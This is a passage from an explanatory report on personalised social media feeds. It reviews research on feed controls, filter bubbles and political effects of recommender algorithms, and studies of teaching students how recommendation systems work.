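The best argument for controls is that they let users tell the platform whether they want more of what they watched, which it can't learn from watch time. In *Comments to Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security*, Johnson and Kertai (2026), writing for a technology-policy think tank, favour tools that let people shape their feeds over bans on personalised recommendation. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) argues that personalisation benefits young people and helps make services safe and usable for them. Controls could preserve those benefits while letting people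 remove what they don't want.

Critics object that these controls leave students to fix problems the companies created. CommonWealth Beacon's *Your teenager is still figuring out who they are*, an opinion piece, complains that the Meta settlement largely leaves personalised feeds in place and merely lets families turn them off. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) argues that requiring chronological feeds misses the main issue, which is how to design recommender systems that serve people's long-term interests.

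Evidence on how people use the controls supports the objection. The participants with the simpler version of Compass were young, paid and personally trained to use it, but they still left the controls alone. A tired 15-year-old who has never opened the settings is unlikely to use them more. Some controls may not work even for people who try them. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* that more than half of the 86 child-safety features in one test were broken, buried or missing. The test covered safety features in general, so it doesn't give a failure rate for feed controls. But Duffy (2026) notes in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* that companies have long pointed to such features as proof that they put young users' wellbeing first.

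Trattner wants much stronger controls but says they can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. Defaults matter most for problems that users don't think to mention. People who tried Compass mostly asked for subjects, such as the Champions League or Beatles history, and seldom mentioned variety, pace or compulsive use. Companies have a reason to welcome requests for subjects, since Ammon News describes customisable feeds as a way to increase engagement. One of the Irish boys suspected something similar.

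## Whether a trained feed becomes a filter bubble

Around 2010 the American internet activist Eli Pariser noticed that his conservative friends had vanished from his Facebook feed. He had been clicking more often on links from liberal friends, and the feed had adapted. In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, he argued that personalised selection was shutting each person into a separate world of information. A filter bubble is the narrowed range of content that results from this selection. He wrote that people are alone in their bubbles, can't see them and never chose to enter them.

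He claimed that personalised feeds narrow what people see, that this narrowing changes what they believe, and that people can't see the bubble, which would make it hard to undo. These claims need separate tests, because a feed could show a student little except football without changing her opinions, and she might know exactly why it was doing so.

### Echo chambers and rabbit holes

*FilterTube*, Tracking Exposed's study of YouTube after the 2020 US election, distinguishes filter bubbles from echo chambers. It treats a filter bubble as a direct effect of personalisation, whereas people create an echo chamber themselves by sharing and finding information among others who already agree with them. A group chat of friends who all support the same party can be an echo chamber without any recommender system.

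A "rabbit hole" is a run of recommendations that get more and more extreme. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025; not the Liu whose team audited YouTube's buttons) point out that a filter bubble only requires the system to favour videos the user agrees with, while a rabbit hole also requires those videos to become more extreme over time. When they analysed transcripts of the videos that YouTube recommended on two political issues, they found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones, as one would expect by chance, since most videos are milder than an extreme one. They also cite an audit by Haroon and colleagues which found that recommendations did become more extreme, but only slightly.

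These categories overlap in practice. If a user decides to follow a stranger whose posts the feed recommended, both the user's choice and the recommender system contributed to the connection.

### Algorithmic and chronological feeds on X

Researchers can only call a feed narrow by comparing it with something else, usually a chronological feed. But a chronological feed isn't a neutral standard, because it shows posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow and so may already be an echo chamber.

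Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, compared X's algorithmic and chronological timelines with 243 adult users in the United States. Most were men, 62.5% leaned Democrat and 85% had some college education. A browser extension recorded the posts they saw during one week in late 2023. It then restricted each person to one of the two timelines, chosen at random, for a week, and to the other for the week after.

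Posts linking to news outlets made up 0.94% of what people saw in the algorithmic week and 3.26% in the chronological week. The researchers then measured how well the news matched each user's politics by multiplying the user's score, from −3 (extremely liberal) to +3 (extremely conservative), by the outlet's rating, from −42 to +42. A higher result means a closer match. The *New York Times* is rated −8.13, so a link to it scores 24.39 for an extremely liberal user and −8.13 for a slightly conservative one.

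Wang and colleagues found that the chronological timeline showed people more news from their own side, and more extreme news, than the algorithm did. They had expected the opposite. The chronological timeline scored 2.82 points higher for agreement, and its news sources were 1.2 points further from the political centre. In their abstract, they also describe the algorithm's news as slightly more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant.

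This is evidence against a filter bubble in news on X, but it covers only a small part of what people saw. Fewer than one post in fifty linked to a rated news outlet, and people also post political opinions without linking to anything. In the first week, two-thirds of the posts participants saw came from outside both timelines, for instance from profile pages.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) examined all kinds of posts. As part of a larger experiment in summer 2023, several hundred American adults ran software that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

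| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative share of political posts, for Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Conservative share of political posts, for Republicans and Independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

Both studies found that the algorithm greatly reduced news. It also showed Democrats more posts from the other side, though these were still less than a tenth of the political posts in their feeds. But for users on both sides, it promoted activists from their own side more strongly than opposing ones. Whether X's algorithm narrows a feed therefore depends on whether the researcher counts opinions, types of account or links to newspapers.

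### Variety in music

Music makes it possible to study narrowing without politics. Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the guides*, analysed a year of listening by 8,639 paying subscribers to Deezer in France, about 51 million plays in 2019. For each play, they knew whether the listener had chosen the song, an algorithm had suggested it or Deezer's staff had put it in a playlist. They sorted the subscribers into four groups by how they usually found music. This is how a typical member of each group listened:

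| Group | Subscribers | Own choice | Algorithm | Staff playlists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly algorithmic | 989 | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| More reliant on staff playlists | 655 | 55% | 7% | 38% |
| Mostly own choice | 1,614 | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Almost entirely own choice | 5,381 | 94% | 2% | 4% |

Their main measure of variety was the number of different songs divided by the number of plays. Someone who plays 40 songs a total of 100 times scores 0.4, and someone who never repeats a song scores 1. Among people who listened equally often, those who chose almost everything themselves scored lowest. The other three groups had similar scores. CNRS News reports that listeners who often followed the algorithm heard more varied and less popular music than most FM music stations play.

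People may turn to the algorithm because they want variety, so this comparison doesn't prove that the algorithm broadened anyone's listening. The measure also ignores how similar the songs are, so a student who plays 100 nearly identical piano pieces once each gets a perfect score. Villermet and colleagues avoided genres, and a Deezer researcher explained to CNRS News that results can change a lot depending on whether one star counts as pop or rap. Earlier research on Spotify measured how alike a listener's songs were and found that people who relied on recommendations heard less varied music.

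Villermet and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the listener, and prefer the term "filter niches". Coavoux and Aussant (2025) used French survey data from 2018 to compare people who used streaming services with similar people who didn't. They found that streaming increased the variety of people's music, films and especially television programmes. But streaming services also offer a huge catalogue and a search box, so the recommender system may not have caused the increase.

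### Experiments on adults' political beliefs

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta. Guess and colleagues (2023) moved randomly selected users to a chronological feed for three months. More than 23,000 adults took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content users saw and reduced their engagement, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

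A related experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested the filter bubble more directly. They reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, also for three months and with a sample of more than 23,000. This had no measurable effect on the users' political attitudes either. Brendan Nyhan, an American political scientist, is a different person from Megan Nyhan, the first author of the study of 87 Irish students.

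Liu, Hu and colleagues instead tried making recommendations more one-sided. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments between 2021 and 2024 with 8,883 people in the United States. In the first three experiments, each participant began with a video about either gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from sets of four recommendations. Either two or three of the videos in each set took the same side as the video just watched, depending on the participant's group. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

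The more one-sided recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points, but opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most of the effects on opinion were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

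In the fourth experiment, the researchers simulated a rabbit hole by assigning people a sequence of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Participants could not choose what to watch. This didn't produce substantial polarisation either. In the earlier experiments, the first video did affect moderates' opinions, so the participants were not impossible to persuade.

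Gauthier and colleagues got a different result on X itself. They paid 4,965 active users in the United States to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because they knew which feed each person had used before, they could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed:

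| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second were. Turning the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction across the policy and current-events questions combined, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Neither turning it on nor turning it off affected which party people supported or how they felt about the opposing party.

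The asymmetry may have come from the accounts people followed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists, and would have kept seeing their posts after switching back. People who had used the algorithm for years had probably followed such accounts already, so turning it off changed less. This could also help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes in 2020, since their experiment only turned the algorithm off. But only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had deliberately chosen it. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that such people might react differently for reasons the survey didn't measure.

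The result of the experiment on X also differs from Pariser's fear that feeds would strengthen each person's existing views. If that had happened, liberals would have become more liberal. Instead, opinions moved in one direction, mainly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can influence opinions, but weaker evidence that it creates separate bubbles.

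Other recent experiments changed how feeds rank posts. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes a miniature social network with about 1,500 participants. Around 500 of them reacted to short posts arguing about political and social topics, and the researchers used those reactions to build feeds for the other 1,000. People found posts with high engagement interesting and insightful, but these posts were more likely to leave them with polarised and inaccurate beliefs. Ranking posts by approval from several different groups sometimes brought people closer together, but the effects varied considerably by topic. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down in X users' feeds changed how those users felt about the other party.

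### What a short experiment can miss

Liu, Hu and colleagues could reliably detect changes of about 0.02 to 0.04 on their scale. If a real feed moved a viewer's opinion by 0.005 a week, an experiment of this size would not detect the change after one session. Such changes could add up to 0.26 in a year, but they might not, because people forget videos, argue with friends and see other things.

Liu, Hu and colleagues argue that a short test is still informative. They reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the journal that published theirs, and found that people typically spent 101 seconds with the material meant to persuade them, yet many of the experiments had clear effects. If one-sided recommendations were quickly radicalising large numbers of people, 23 minutes should have been long enough to see some sign of it. Their own experiments can't rule out effects that take months or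 that occur in a small number of vulnerable people.

University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, while political identity could take much longer to change.

A single session also leaves out most of the feedback loop. On the imitation YouTube, recommendations were based on the last video, and no model learned from the viewer over time. Real systems do learn over time. According to *Breaking the Loop* (2026), the model that ranks the YouTube Music home page trains continuously on the past four weeks of what users saw and did, so its earlier rankings affect what it learns next.

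*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated such a loop using data from music streaming and online shopping. Each individual's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender system tested. How heavily people relied on recommendations mainly affected how varied their consumption was at the start, not whether it declined. If real listeners behave like the simulated ones, their listening could look varied at any given moment while slowly narrowing. But real people also get bored and search for something new, which a simulation may not capture well.

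### Learning about aliens from a personalised feed

Political experiments begin with people who already have opinions, but Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, tested whether personalisation can mislead people about a subject they know nothing about. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports that they recruited 343 people online and included 200 in the final analysis.

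Participants had to learn to sort invented aliens into eight categories. Each alien had six features, such as brightness and curvature, which participants revealed by clicking grey boxes. After 128 aliens, they sorted new ones and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

For some groups, an algorithm modelled on YouTube's chose the aliens. It estimated how likely a person was to reveal each feature:

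Estimate = (1 + times revealed) / (2 + aliens seen)

If someone had revealed brightness on 8 of the first 10 aliens, the algorithm would estimate 9/12, or 75%, for that feature. It used these estimates to predict which of 32 possible aliens would get the most clicks from that person. It then picked one of the top 12 at random, favouring those with higher predictions. Like a video feed, it was designed to increase engagement and did not reward learning. A control group saw all eight categories equally often and had to reveal every feature. Another group chose which categories to study.

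People in the personalised groups looked at fewer features and saw a narrower range of aliens. In the two sets of categories used for the main analysis, 109 of the 120 people with personalised sequences missed at least one of the eight categories entirely. The personalised groups also sorted new aliens less accurately than the control group. They tended to put aliens from unfamiliar categories into ones they knew, often with high confidence. The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns* quotes the researchers as describing "inflated confidence about their inaccurate decisions" for categories that people had rarely seen.

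The group that chose its own categories is a more useful comparison than the control group, which had to look at everything. Participants who chose their own categories studied them fairly evenly and learned them about as well as the control group did, so freedom to choose didn't cause the problem by itself.

The evidence also has weaknesses. Personalisation made no clear difference with a third set of categories, partly because even the control group confused those categories. For the two main sets, the evidence was weaker on a simpler measure of accuracy. Another test, in which people judged whether two aliens belonged together, gave no reliable evidence of a difference. Each combination of group and category set had only about 20 people.

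Even so, a student could make a similar mistake with a real feed. The Dutch pupil who thought that not much happens in Israel also treated a partial selection as complete. Turner worries about children who use such feeds to learn about the world. The worry is plausible, but a child can also ask a teacher or open a book, while the participants could learn only from the aliens that the algorithm chose.

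### Seeing the bubble and getting out of it

Adults on X could partly see the filter bubble that Pariser called invisible. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people whose timelines contained more conservative or more liberal news generally described them that way. They were worse at judging the quality of the news than its political slant, and those who saw more reliable news trusted the news on X slightly less.

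Feeds also respond when people change their behaviour. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used artificial accounts that started with real users' viewing histories. According to a summary by Liu, Hu and colleagues, an extremist history quickly stopped influencing YouTube's recommendations once an account switched to moderate videos. On TikTok, accounts could also reduce how often a topic appeared, though it often returned if they started watching it again.

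Accounts that a user follows are more persistent. Gauthier and colleagues found that after people had spent seven weeks with X's algorithm turned on, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off doesn't change the list of accounts a user follows, so anyone who wants to undo this has to go through that list.

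### Steering towards variety, or away from it

Students who train their feeds can make them more varied or less varied. Many of the Chinese users searched for new subjects to get more variety, and the Dutch boy held back likes so that he would keep seeing different opinions. But a student can use the same techniques to remove every view she dislikes. On Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok accounts, a single subject quickly took over much of the feed.

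More control does not necessarily bring more variety. In the Deezer data, the listeners who chose almost everything themselves repeated songs the most. Repeating music is harmless, but someone who keeps choosing familiar kinds of news can create an echo chamber with the tools meant to protect her from a filter bubble.

Steering also makes part of a bubble easier to see. A student who rejects gym videos knows she asked for fewer of them, but may not notice what else the system has removed or what it now shows her instead.

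Haroon and colleagues tried to broaden the feeds of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Their software played balanced news videos in the background so that YouTube would infer that the users were interested in them. According to Liu, Hu and colleagues, this led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. A broader feed may still be worth having, but it won't necessarily make people's views more moderate.

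### Evidence about students

The participants in the experiments on political beliefs were all American adults. Those in Gauthier and colleagues' study were about 50 on average, and many had presumably supported the same party for decades. A 16-year-old's views may be less settled and so easier to change. But she may also skip political videos altogether, and we can't tell from these experiments which matters more. Heavy use is another difference. The Annenberg School for Communication cites a Pew Research Center finding that about one in five American teenagers use some platforms "almost constantly".

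The best evidence on what young people see in their feeds comes from the TikTok histories that Masood and colleagues collected, mostly from users aged 18 to 24. Their viewing was concentrated on a few subjects each day, but most of those subjects changed by the next day. This looks more like a series of short-lived bubbles than a single sealed one. However, a feed could cover many subjects over a month and still give only one side of each, and sorting videos by visual and audio similarity might not detect this.

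In studies of young people, the best-supported part of Pariser's claim is that they overlook the filter, though not in the way he described. The Dutch pupils knew that software selected their posts but still believed they were seeing a variety of opinions. Knowing more about algorithms doesn't always help. In Chung's survey, the young Americans who understood them better were less likely to engage with opposing views.

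One American college student, quoted in Claremont Colleges' *The Problem With Personalization*, worried that prediction would "push a lot of people towards the same cultural and political endpoint", which is almost the reverse of Pariser's fear. Some research supports the student's concern. *Breaking the Loop* cites a simulation by Chaney and colleagues in which training a recommender system on behaviour that its own recommendations had influenced made users more alike, without giving them correspondingly better recommendations.

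## What students learn about AI from feeds and from lessons

Students who train a feed deal with machine learning every day but may not think of the feed as AI. In a Gallup survey of 4,000 US adults, 99% had used at least one product containing AI in the past week, but 64% didn't realise it (Semafor, *Most people don’t know AI is backing their everyday apps*). The products included streaming services, shopping sites and social media (Axios, *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows*, 2025).

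The people who said they had used AI may not have been thinking of a feed. Most respondents knew that assistants such as Siri and Alexa use AI, but fewer knew that streaming services do. This fits Ofcom's finding that most British internet users know about algorithms that tailor content, since people can know that software selects their posts without calling it AI.

The share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But when Pew asked which technology first came to mind, chatbots were the most common answer, and about one in ten people named robots or science fiction. People may therefore have learned a lot about AI without connecting any of it to their feeds.

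### What pupils think AI is

For Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher, in *What Do Children Think About AI?*, 233 primary-school pupils in Cyprus, aged 9 to 12, defined AI, drew it and picked examples of it from eight pictures. The survey ran from November 2023 to April 2024. These are the choices for seven of the pictures:

| Picture | Pupils who chose it as AI |
|---|---|
| Robot | 199 (85%) |
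| ChatGPT | 172 (74%) |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 168 (72%) |
| TikTok | 115 (49%) |
| Facebook | 109 (47%) |
| Car park with free spaces marked | 87 (37%) |
| Landline phone | 42 (18%) |

About half the pupils chose TikTok, but fewer may have known that a feed learns from its users. One pupil defined AI as "all electronic devices", and a child who believes this would choose TikTok for the wrong reason. Another 42 choices went to the landline phone, which suggests that such reasoning, or guessing, was fairly common. When the pupils had to think of AI applications themselves, only 33 mentioned social media. The sample also isn't representative, since only seven of the 180 invited schools took part.

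In *Finnish 5th and 6th grade students' pre-instructional conceptions of artificial intelligence*, Mertala, Fagerlund and Calderon (2022) surveyed 195 pupils before they had any lessons on AI. Almost none mentioned that AI systems learn from data, and many described AI as having a mind like a person's.

Mertala and Fagerlund (2023), in *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the misconceptions of 195 pupils into three kinds. Some pupils thought AI meant people's own thinking, some imagined a human-like being, and some imagined a machine with its knowledge already installed. The third idea would be the most misleading about a feed, because it implies that the feed doesn't learn from what a student watches. Most of the pupils rated their own knowledge of AI as low, and the researchers take this as a sign that the misconceptions were superficial. If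 so, they should be easier to correct.

### What daily use teaches and what it hides

Using a feed can teach students some general facts about machine learning. The Dutch pupils worked out that the system learns from what people do. The Californian student whose Instagram page was still full of Disney saw that predictions can be wrong or out of date. The Irish girl who found her recommendations "too good" and scrolled for ages noticed that a system can hold her attention without giving her what she wants.

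Other parts of the process aren't visible on the screen. If a student watches a skateboarding video and then gets one about surfing, the system may have matched the subjects, or it may have found that other people who watched the first video also watched the second. Her feed would look the same in both cases. She also can't see what the system has inferred about her, how engineers trained the model or how much the company values each response.

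Researchers often cite a survey by Mertala and colleagues for the claim that everyday use rarely gives children a scientific understanding of AI. *An XAI Social Media Platform for Teaching K-12 Students AI-Driven Profiling* (Pope, Kahila and colleagues, 2024) cites it to argue that children need lessons at school because using social media doesn't teach them how it works. The survey supports this only in part, because its questions were about AI in general. A child may know that watching cat videos brings more cat videos but not think to mention it when asked what AI is.

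A fairer test is to ask children about a feed, as Vartiainen and colleagues did in 2024 before teaching 209 Finnish pupils about social media. They described Jarmo, an invented boy who uses Instagram every day, and asked how Instagram works out what he is like. Of the 183 pupils who took the test, 85% mentioned some data that Instagram could use, although often in very general terms. When asked how other people's activity affects Jarmo's recommendations, more than half gave no answer, or an irrelevant or wrong one, and fewer than 3% explained that Instagram compares him with similar users.

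The claim therefore holds up well for the comparison between users, but less well for the effect of a user's own behaviour. If anything, the answers overstate what children learn from use alone, because the same classes had taken part in AI workshops the year before. The University of Eastern Finland's *AI education in Finland* describes what appear to be those workshops, in which more than 200 fourth- and seventh-graders designed AI apps and got better at explaining AI. Comparing heavy social media users with light ones would test the claim more directly. Vartiainen and colleagues asked pupils how much they used social media, but their article doesn't make that comparison.

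### A profiling game and a simulated social network

The Finnish lessons were two workshops of one and a half to two hours each. The researcher who led them had primary teaching experience and already knew the pupils from the previous year.

In the first workshop, pupils played the profiling game in pairs, building a profile of a mystery person. The teacher's screen showed one clue at a time, such as a song the person had played or a place they had shared, and the pairs revised their profiles after each clue. At the end, the class compared the profiles on the screen and listed what a company could collect about them and what it could infer.

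The second workshop used Somekone, an imitation of Instagram that runs in a web browser. Pope and colleagues explain that its standard feed contains 727 pictures, which two classes of eighth-graders selected and labelled. One pupil scrolls through the pictures on one device and can like, share or comment on them, while a partner watches on a second device what the software does with this behaviour:

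1. **Tracking.** The second device lists every action as it happens. In one example, a pupil looks at a picture for 7.1 seconds and likes it, and the software gives the picture an engagement score of 3 out of 10.
2. **Profiling.** The software combines the scores with the labels on the pictures to estimate which topics interest the pupil. It shows them as a cloud of words that changes as the pupil scrolls.
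3. **Comparing users.** The classroom projector shows the whole class as a network and groups pupils who have similar profiles.
4. **Recommending.** The second device shows the next five pictures before they reach the feed, with the reasons for choosing them. A picture may match the pupil's topics, may have appealed to similar classmates or may be a random choice.

Students can also switch to another recommendation method and see on a map which pictures they are now likely to get or miss. The student who was shown the surfing video could only guess why it had appeared, whereas in Somekone she could have looked up the reason and perhaps found that it was recommended because of a classmate's likes.

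The simulator is much simpler than a real platform, as Vartiainen and colleagues acknowledge. The pupils also used nicknames and pretended to be someone else, because everyone could see their activity on the projector. This protected their privacy, but the profiles on the screen belonged to invented characters.

### What changed after four hours

About a week after the second workshop, 191 pupils answered the questions about Jarmo again. The researchers sorted the answers by how much they explained:

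| What the answer contained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed range of the data Instagram collects | 9.8% | 30.9% |
| Nothing correct about the influence of other users | 57.4% | 35.6% |
| Comparison between Jarmo and similar users | 2.7% | 16.2% |
| Nothing relevant about how Instagram keeps Jarmo on the app | 22.4% | 13.1% |
| An advanced explanation of how it keeps him there | 0.6% | 9.4% |

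The third row is the most interesting because it concerns something pupils can't see in their own feeds. One eighth-grader described collaborative filtering, explaining that Instagram might show Jarmo dogs "because other people who like cats have also liked dogs".

Students made slower progress in explaining how Instagram keeps people using it. The most advanced answers mentioned tactics like provoking strong emotions or showing what similar users liked. Answers one level down, which said that Instagram uses Jarmo's past behaviour to target content, became less common (9.3% before, 6.3% after). The combined share of answers in the top two levels rose only from about 10% to 16%.

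The pupils' confidence improved more than their explanations did. The share who felt they knew how recommendation works rose from 52% to 80%, and the share who felt aware of how other users affect their recommendations rose from 51% to 73%. Yet more than a third still wrote nothing correct about the influence of other users. Some of them may have understood more than they wrote, since most answers were only a sentence or two long.

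The main weakness is that Vartiainen and colleagues describe no comparison group. Every student took the lessons and answered the same questions before and after, so they may have learned from the first test what to listen for. A class that took both tests without any lessons would have shown how much of the improvement came from the testing itself. Testing probably doesn't explain all of it, as few children would work out collaborative filtering just from hearing a question about Jarmo. But the study can't show whether students learned more from the simulator than they would have from a good explanation at the blackboard.

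A week is also a short time, and Vartiainen and colleagues cite research showing that children's first ideas can survive years of teaching and coexist with the scientific ones. A pupil might answer the question about Jarmo correctly in May but say "Instagram shows him what he likes" again by autumn. The test also resembled the lesson, since Somekone looks like Instagram and the questions were about Instagram.

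### Showing teenagers their own histories

Algorithmic Mirror is a tool that lets teenagers explore their own viewing history. Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling*, argue that lessons based on games or invented data are hard for young people to apply to their own lives. They tested the tool on 27 teenagers aged 12 to 16. Sixteen lived in Japan, and most of the others lived in Britain or elsewhere in Europe.

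Each participant asked YouTube, Netflix or TikTok for their viewing history and uploaded it, with help from the researchers. The histories contained between 100 and 60,000 videos. A language model wrote a short description of each video, and a second model turned the descriptions into lists of numbers. The tool then drew a map with similar videos close together, a different colour for each platform and labels for the main topics. Participants could move a slider to see how the map changed over the years. They explored it for about 40 minutes in total and talked about what they saw.

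Most participants already knew that recommendations depend on what they watch, but few had thought about how long a company keeps a record of it. One 14-year-old, who no longer watched the same things on TikTok as a year earlier, asked "what would be the point in it saving the data from last year". Some participants then found entries from 2015, when they were four or five. Another 14-year-old called the map "a copy of their childhood over the years".

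Participants also learned from the map's mistakes that their viewing history doesn't show why they watched something. One found a group of videos labelled "writing assistance" and worked out that they were probably advertisements for Grammarly, a writing tool, which YouTube had stored in the history. A 12-year-old who didn't like the piano found it listed among their interests. Another participant had watched videos about performance pressure in K-pop and pointed out that a system might infer that they were nervous about a performance of their own.

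Almost all participants said they had become more aware of how much data companies collect. But the researchers didn't test their understanding before and after, and had no comparison group. They also didn't compare the tool with a simulator, so the study doesn't show whether real histories teach more than invented ones. More than half had trouble understanding how recommendations work on services such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts, and only five had uploaded TikTok data.

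Students could also learn something false from the tool. The researchers' software drew the map, and YouTube's own profile of the same person could be quite different, but one 14-year-old said of the videos on the map, "that's what the, the algorithm thinks I am". A map that combines three services can also suggest that they exchange viewing histories. It can't show whether they do, because the participants supplied the files themselves. A teacher who used the tool would need to explain both points.

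### Recommendation with torches and lenses

*Briteller* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses beams of light to teach the dot product, which X calculates to match posts to users.

Briteller recommends snacks using three torches, one each for sugar, salt and fat. Each beam passes through two sets of polarising film, which students turn with knobs to let through anything from none of the light (0) to all of it (1). On the sugar beam, the first knob represents how much the user likes sugar and the second represents how much sugar the snack contains. The light that gets through both sets represents the two numbers multiplied together. A lens then merges the three beams into one dot, which represents the sum. The dot's brightness represents the system's prediction of how much the user will like the snack.

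A student who loves sugar and salt but hates fat has the list (1, 1, 0). A snack with a little sugar, no salt and a lot of fat has the list (0.1, 0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 0.1, so the dot is almost dark.

Ten students aged 11 and 12 tried Briteller in the first study. Another ten, aged 11 to 16, took part in the second at two summer camps in New York State. They also used a tablet that drew the beams on the screen and displayed the numbers. Zhou and colleagues tested both groups before and after, and marked each answer from 0 to 3:

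| Average score | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| What does a recommender system predict? | 0.4 → 2.8 | 1.0 → 2.7 |
| How does it calculate the prediction? | 0.4 → 2.2 | 0.4 → 3.0 |
| Calculate one from (1, 9, 2) and (7, 0, 1) | 0.6 → 1.8 | 0.4 → 2.7 |

The answer to the last question is 7 + 0 + 2 = 9. The improvement on that question was not statistically significant in the first study, but it was in the second. The numbers on the tablet may have helped, and several students used them to explain the calculation. But six of the ten students in the second study were 15 or 16, so age could also explain some of the difference. Neither study had a comparison group.

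The students learned a lot by trying things out. In the second study, four of them first thought the films subtracted light. Three of these students, and another who had thought the step was addition, found the right answer by experimenting, particularly with extreme settings such as 0. Three students who made mistakes in simple spoken arithmetic could still reason about the system with the beams.

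Some students could not separate the idea of a recommender system from the equipment used to teach it. After the first study, three of the ten students still answered questions about recommender systems in terms of light. One wrote that when you turn the knobs up, "the circle gets brighter". Two others could describe recommendation only for snacks, although the question was about recommender systems in general.

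Briteller also leaves out most of what makes a feed hard to understand. Students enter their own tastes, so the system doesn't have to learn from their behaviour, and it doesn't use other people's data. Briteller and Somekone would work well together, because Somekone shows where the numbers come from and Briteller shows what a system can do with them. Without any prompting from the test, one student found a preference that a list of three ingredients can't express: "I like sweet stuff but I don't like chocolate".

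### Students who run their own audits

A few students have studied feeds much as researchers do. In *How Students Help (Us) Audit Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Pytlík, Macák and Tvaroh (2026) describe auditing Instagram for their final project at a Czech secondary school that specialises in computing. They began with a month's internship at KInIT, a research institute in Bratislava, then worked on the project from October 2025 to May 2026.

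The students' system controlled real Android phones. It opened Instagram's short videos, collected details of each one and used an AI model to assess the content. It then used rules to determine how a teenager with a given age, gender and interests would react, and liked or skipped the video accordingly. The students had to make the swipes look human so Instagram wouldn't block the accounts.

The students used four phones, two simulating teenagers who searched for harmful content and two simulating teenagers with ordinary interests. Harmful videos made up 3% of the first group's feed and none of the second group's. About 16% of the second group's feed matched its interests. The students noticed that Instagram's safety features made harmful videos hard to find at the start. Each group had only two phones, so these figures are preliminary and not reliable estimates.

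The project was impressive and came second in two national competitions, but it provides very limited evidence about learning. Although the three students write that they grew as programmers and as people, nobody tested their understanding of recommender systems before or after the project. They had also chosen a computing school, had months to spare, and could borrow phones and get advice from a research institute.

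Shorter audits in class have looked at other kinds of AI. In *Learning about Data, Algorithms, and Algorithmic Justice on TikTok* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024), 18 teenagers aged 14 and 15 spent two hours testing TikTok and Snapchat filters that turn a face into an anime drawing. They tried the filters on each other and on pictures of well-known artists, and found that the filters failed on some dark-skinned people and drew some people as the wrong gender.

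The teenagers disagreed about what this meant. Some blamed the filter, but others thought it worked equally well for everyone and blamed the users. Some saw no problem even after a filter had got their own race or gender wrong. Several suggested training filters on more varied pictures, and a few wanted regulation.

CRAFT's *How can I audit the algorithms behind everyday social media filters?* offers a similar lesson for high schools. Students get a ready-made set of pictures from before and after a TikTok filter, form a hypothesis and check it against the data. A feed is harder to audit this way because each student sees a different one and it changes each time a student responds to it, so a class can't easily repeat a test as it could by running the same photograph through a filter again.

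### Other AI and later behaviour

None of these studies tested whether students who understood feeds better also understood chatbots better. The closest direct evidence, from Briteller, is discouraging: some students had trouble applying what they learned about snack recommendations to recommender systems in general. Applying knowledge of feeds to chatbots is a much bigger step. Students who don't think of their feed as AI would also have little reason to apply what they know about it to other kinds of AI.

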